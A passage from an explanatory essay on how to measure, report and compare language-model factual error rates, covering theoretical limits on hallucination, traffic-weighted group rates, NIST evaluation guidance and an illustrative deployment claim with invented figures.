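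This limit assumes that the training data contain no errors and come from the same distribution as users' prompts. Kalai and colleagues call the shared distribution unrealistic and expect more errors without it. The result is compatible with that of Suzuki and colleagues because, as the data grow without limit, the share of examples whose question appears only once shrinks, and the minimum error rate falls towards zero. A model that is not calibrated can also have an error rate below the limit. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never errs, but they add that no model can reach 100% accuracy, since some questions have no available answer.

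*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies errors against an adversary that reveals valid strings rather than writing prompts. The adversary secretly picks a "language", meaning a set of valid strings, from a known collection, and reveals the strings one at a time in an order of its choice. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string that the adversary has not yet shown, and it errs if that string is not in the language. The hallucination rate is the long-run share of steps with an error. An algorithm that errs on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on errs infinitely often, but its rate is zero because the errors become ever rarer, with only 1,000 in the first million steps.

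They prove that for every error rate above zero, up to 100%, there is a collection of languages for which that rate is the lowest any algorithm can achieve. For one collection, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string. These limits don't contradict Suzuki and colleagues, whose examples arrive at random and come with prompts. The limits arise only for uncountable collections, which are too large to number 1, 2, 3 and so on, and must include languages that no program can recognise. For countable collections, Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors. This is consistent with the diagonal proof, because producing some valid string is easier than answering every prompt correctly.

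None of these theorems gives the error rate of a finished chatbot, so a seller cannot cite the inevitability of errors to excuse a high rate, or the possibility of negligible error to claim a low one.

### Group rates with each deployer's own mix

A developer can combine the strengths of the three designs by dividing prompts into groups, measuring the error rate in each group, and publishing the group rates. Each deployer, meaning a company or public body that offers the system to its own users, then calculates

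overall rate = Σ w(g) × r(g)

where r(g) is the error rate in group g and w(g) is that group's share of the deployer's traffic. Suppose the developer of the imaginary chatbot grades 4,000 answers to routine questions, 1,000 to obscure ones and 1,000 to baited ones, and finds rates of 1%, 20% and 60%. The margin of error on the overall rate is 1.96 × √(Σ w(g)² r(g)(1 − r(g))/n(g)), where n(g) is the number of answers graded in the group.

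| Deployer's users | Routine | Obscure | Baited | Error rate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 96% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| General public, with more baiting | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5% | 4.7% | 0.3 |
| Local historians | 50% | 50% | 0% | 10.5% | 1.2 |

Each percentage point of traffic that moves from routine to baited questions adds 0.59 points to the error rate, so a deployer can calculate the effect of a change in use. A plain random sample of 6,000 prompts from the general public would give about the same margin for the first row. But it would contain only about six baited questions, so the margin for the second row would be about two points.

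The calculation works only if the deployer sorts prompts as the developer did. If a deployer in the second row mistook half of its baited questions for routine ones, it would calculate 3.2% instead of 4.7%. The developer therefore has to publish its sorting rules, or the program that applies them.

A group's error rate can also differ between the developer's prompts and a deployer's because prompts within a group vary. Suppose half of the developer's obscure questions were about sport, with an error rate of 5%, and half about local history, with a rate of 35%. The average is 20%, but the historians ask only about local history, so their overall rate is 18% instead of 10.5%. A deployer can detect a difference this large by grading the answers to 300 of its own prompts, since the margin of error would be about 3.5 points. This check would also reveal any effect of the deployer's own instructions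 or documents on the answers.

### Official guidance on generalising from a benchmark

NIST's February 2026 guidance addresses part of this problem. Keller and colleagues define generalized accuracy as accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Its confidence intervals are wider than those for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, because another draw of questions would have given a different score. According to NIST's announcement, some pairs of the 22 models it tested differed significantly in accuracy on the benchmark's own questions but not in generalized accuracy. The developer of the better model in such a pair could say that the model did better on that test, but not that it is better at questions of that kind.

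The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation by √n, is valid for the larger population but gives intervals that are too wide for the benchmark itself. Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty. This model narrows the intervals further but requires extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. NIST wants evaluators to disclose the assumptions behind whichever method they use.

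The difficulty estimates could also help a developer decide how to group prompts. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A developer who sorts prompts into easy and hard by intuition may therefore put prompts with very different error rates in the same group.

None of this turns a test-set rate into a user-weighted one, because "similar questions" means questions like those in the benchmark, whether or not anybody asks them. Other official documents have the same gap. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI evaluators, excludes both the interpretation of results and red-team testing. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program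 to Benchmark Performance*). Hiding the data prevents developers from training a model on the test, but the data may still not resemble real use. Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, reports that the programme is beginning with image analysis.

A draft framework that NIST released in August 2026 comes closest to letting deployers apply their own mix. It gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

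### A model deployment claim

A company that had carried out the grouped test on real conversations could publish a claim like this one, in which all the figures are invented:

> In September 2026, 1.8% of the answers from version 4.2 of our website assistant contained at least one false factual statement (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 2.2%). This figure covers adults in the United Kingdom who typed questions in English with web search on, and excludes business accounts and uploaded files. We graded 6,000 answers that users received, drawn at random within three groups and weighted by each group's share of traffic. The error rate was 1% (± 0.4 percentage points) for routine questions, which were 96% of traffic, 20% (± 2.6) for obscure ones, which were 3.9%, and 60% (± 3.5) for questions with a false premise or meant to elicit a falsehood, which were 0.1%. Refusals made up 2% of answers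 and count as error-free. Our fact-checkers caught 95% of 400 known false answers and wrongly flagged 0.2% of 2,000 known true ones, and we have corrected the rates for these mistakes. In a separate test, five specialists reworded 300 ordinary questions without changing their meaning. With up to 100 attempts per question, they obtained a false answer to 120 of them.

The fact-checkers would have flagged 1.9% of answers before the correction, so their two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. But the 0.2% figure is based on only four wrongly flagged answers, and allowing for that uncertainty widens the interval from 1.5–2.1% to 1.4–2.2%.

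The specialists' 40% success rate is compatible with the 1.8%. If a question has an error probability of 0.5%, simply asking it 100 times produces at least one false answer 39% of the time. The 40% is also not an upper limit on the worst case, because other testers might succeed more often.

A business also can't infer from this claim how likely the assistant is to answer the same question correctly every time. Measuring that requires repeated runs, and a handful is too few for a simple estimate. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimated reliability over 60 attempts from five trials per question. Extrapolating from each question's results alone was off by 13 to 15 percentage points on average. A system that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has a 77% chance of getting all five trials right, and so appearing perfect, but only a 5% chance of getting all 60 right. Using the results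 from all the questions together to estimate how success rates vary reduced the average error to between 1 and 7 points.

Companies often prefer shorter wordings. "Our assistant is 98.2% accurate" might describe the same test, but a reader can't tell whether the figure counts answers or individual claims. If it counts claims, the share of answers containing a falsehood could be several times 1.8%. The wording also leaves out the users, the date and the product version, so nobody could prove the figure wrong.

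The claim "40% fewer factual errors than our previous version" would be true whether the error rate fell from 3% to 1.8% or from 30% to 18%. It also omits which prompts the company used. If the company chose prompts on which the old version had failed, the improvement in ordinary use could be much smaller.

The statement "Extensive red-teaming found no serious errors" omits the number of attempts and the definition of "serious". The company could have made it true by stopping early or allowing only easy prompts.

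### Whether buyers need a single number

There are good reasons to combine the rates into a single number. A buyer comparing ten products may not have time to read ten claims of this length, a ranking has to put products in order, and publishing many rates lets each seller advertise whichever one looks best. But someone has to choose how much weight each rate gets, and that choice can determine which product ranks first.

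Suppose a rival to the imaginary chatbot has error rates of 2% on routine questions, 10% on obscure ones and 20% on baited ones.

| Users | Original chatbot | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| General public, with more baiting | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Local historians | 10.5% | 6.0% |

A ranking based on the general public's questions would lead the historians to the worse product. How refusals are scored can also reverse a ranking. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA with and without a check that withheld its answer unless two attempts agreed. The scores imply that the check cut wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, and correct answers from 71% to 61%. The version without the check ranks first on accuracy, although it makes about three times as many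 errors. If a correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one and a refusal scores zero, the version with the check ranks first, averaging 0.52 points per question against 0.43.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the system is used. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They propose stating the penalty in each question, which works on a test, but they admit that real users rarely state one.

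A regulator or standards body could provide a single number by fixing a standard mix of prompts and a standard penalty, and requiring sellers to publish the group rates alongside the result. US fuel economy labels similarly show city and highway figures next to a combined one. Sellers could not choose the weights that suited them, and a buyer with unusual needs could recalculate from the group rates. The body would have to update the mix as people's questions changed, and developers would probably tune their products to it. If one product has a lower error rate than another in every group, its overall rate is lower under any mix, so a buyer who cares only about errors can rank the two without choosing weights.
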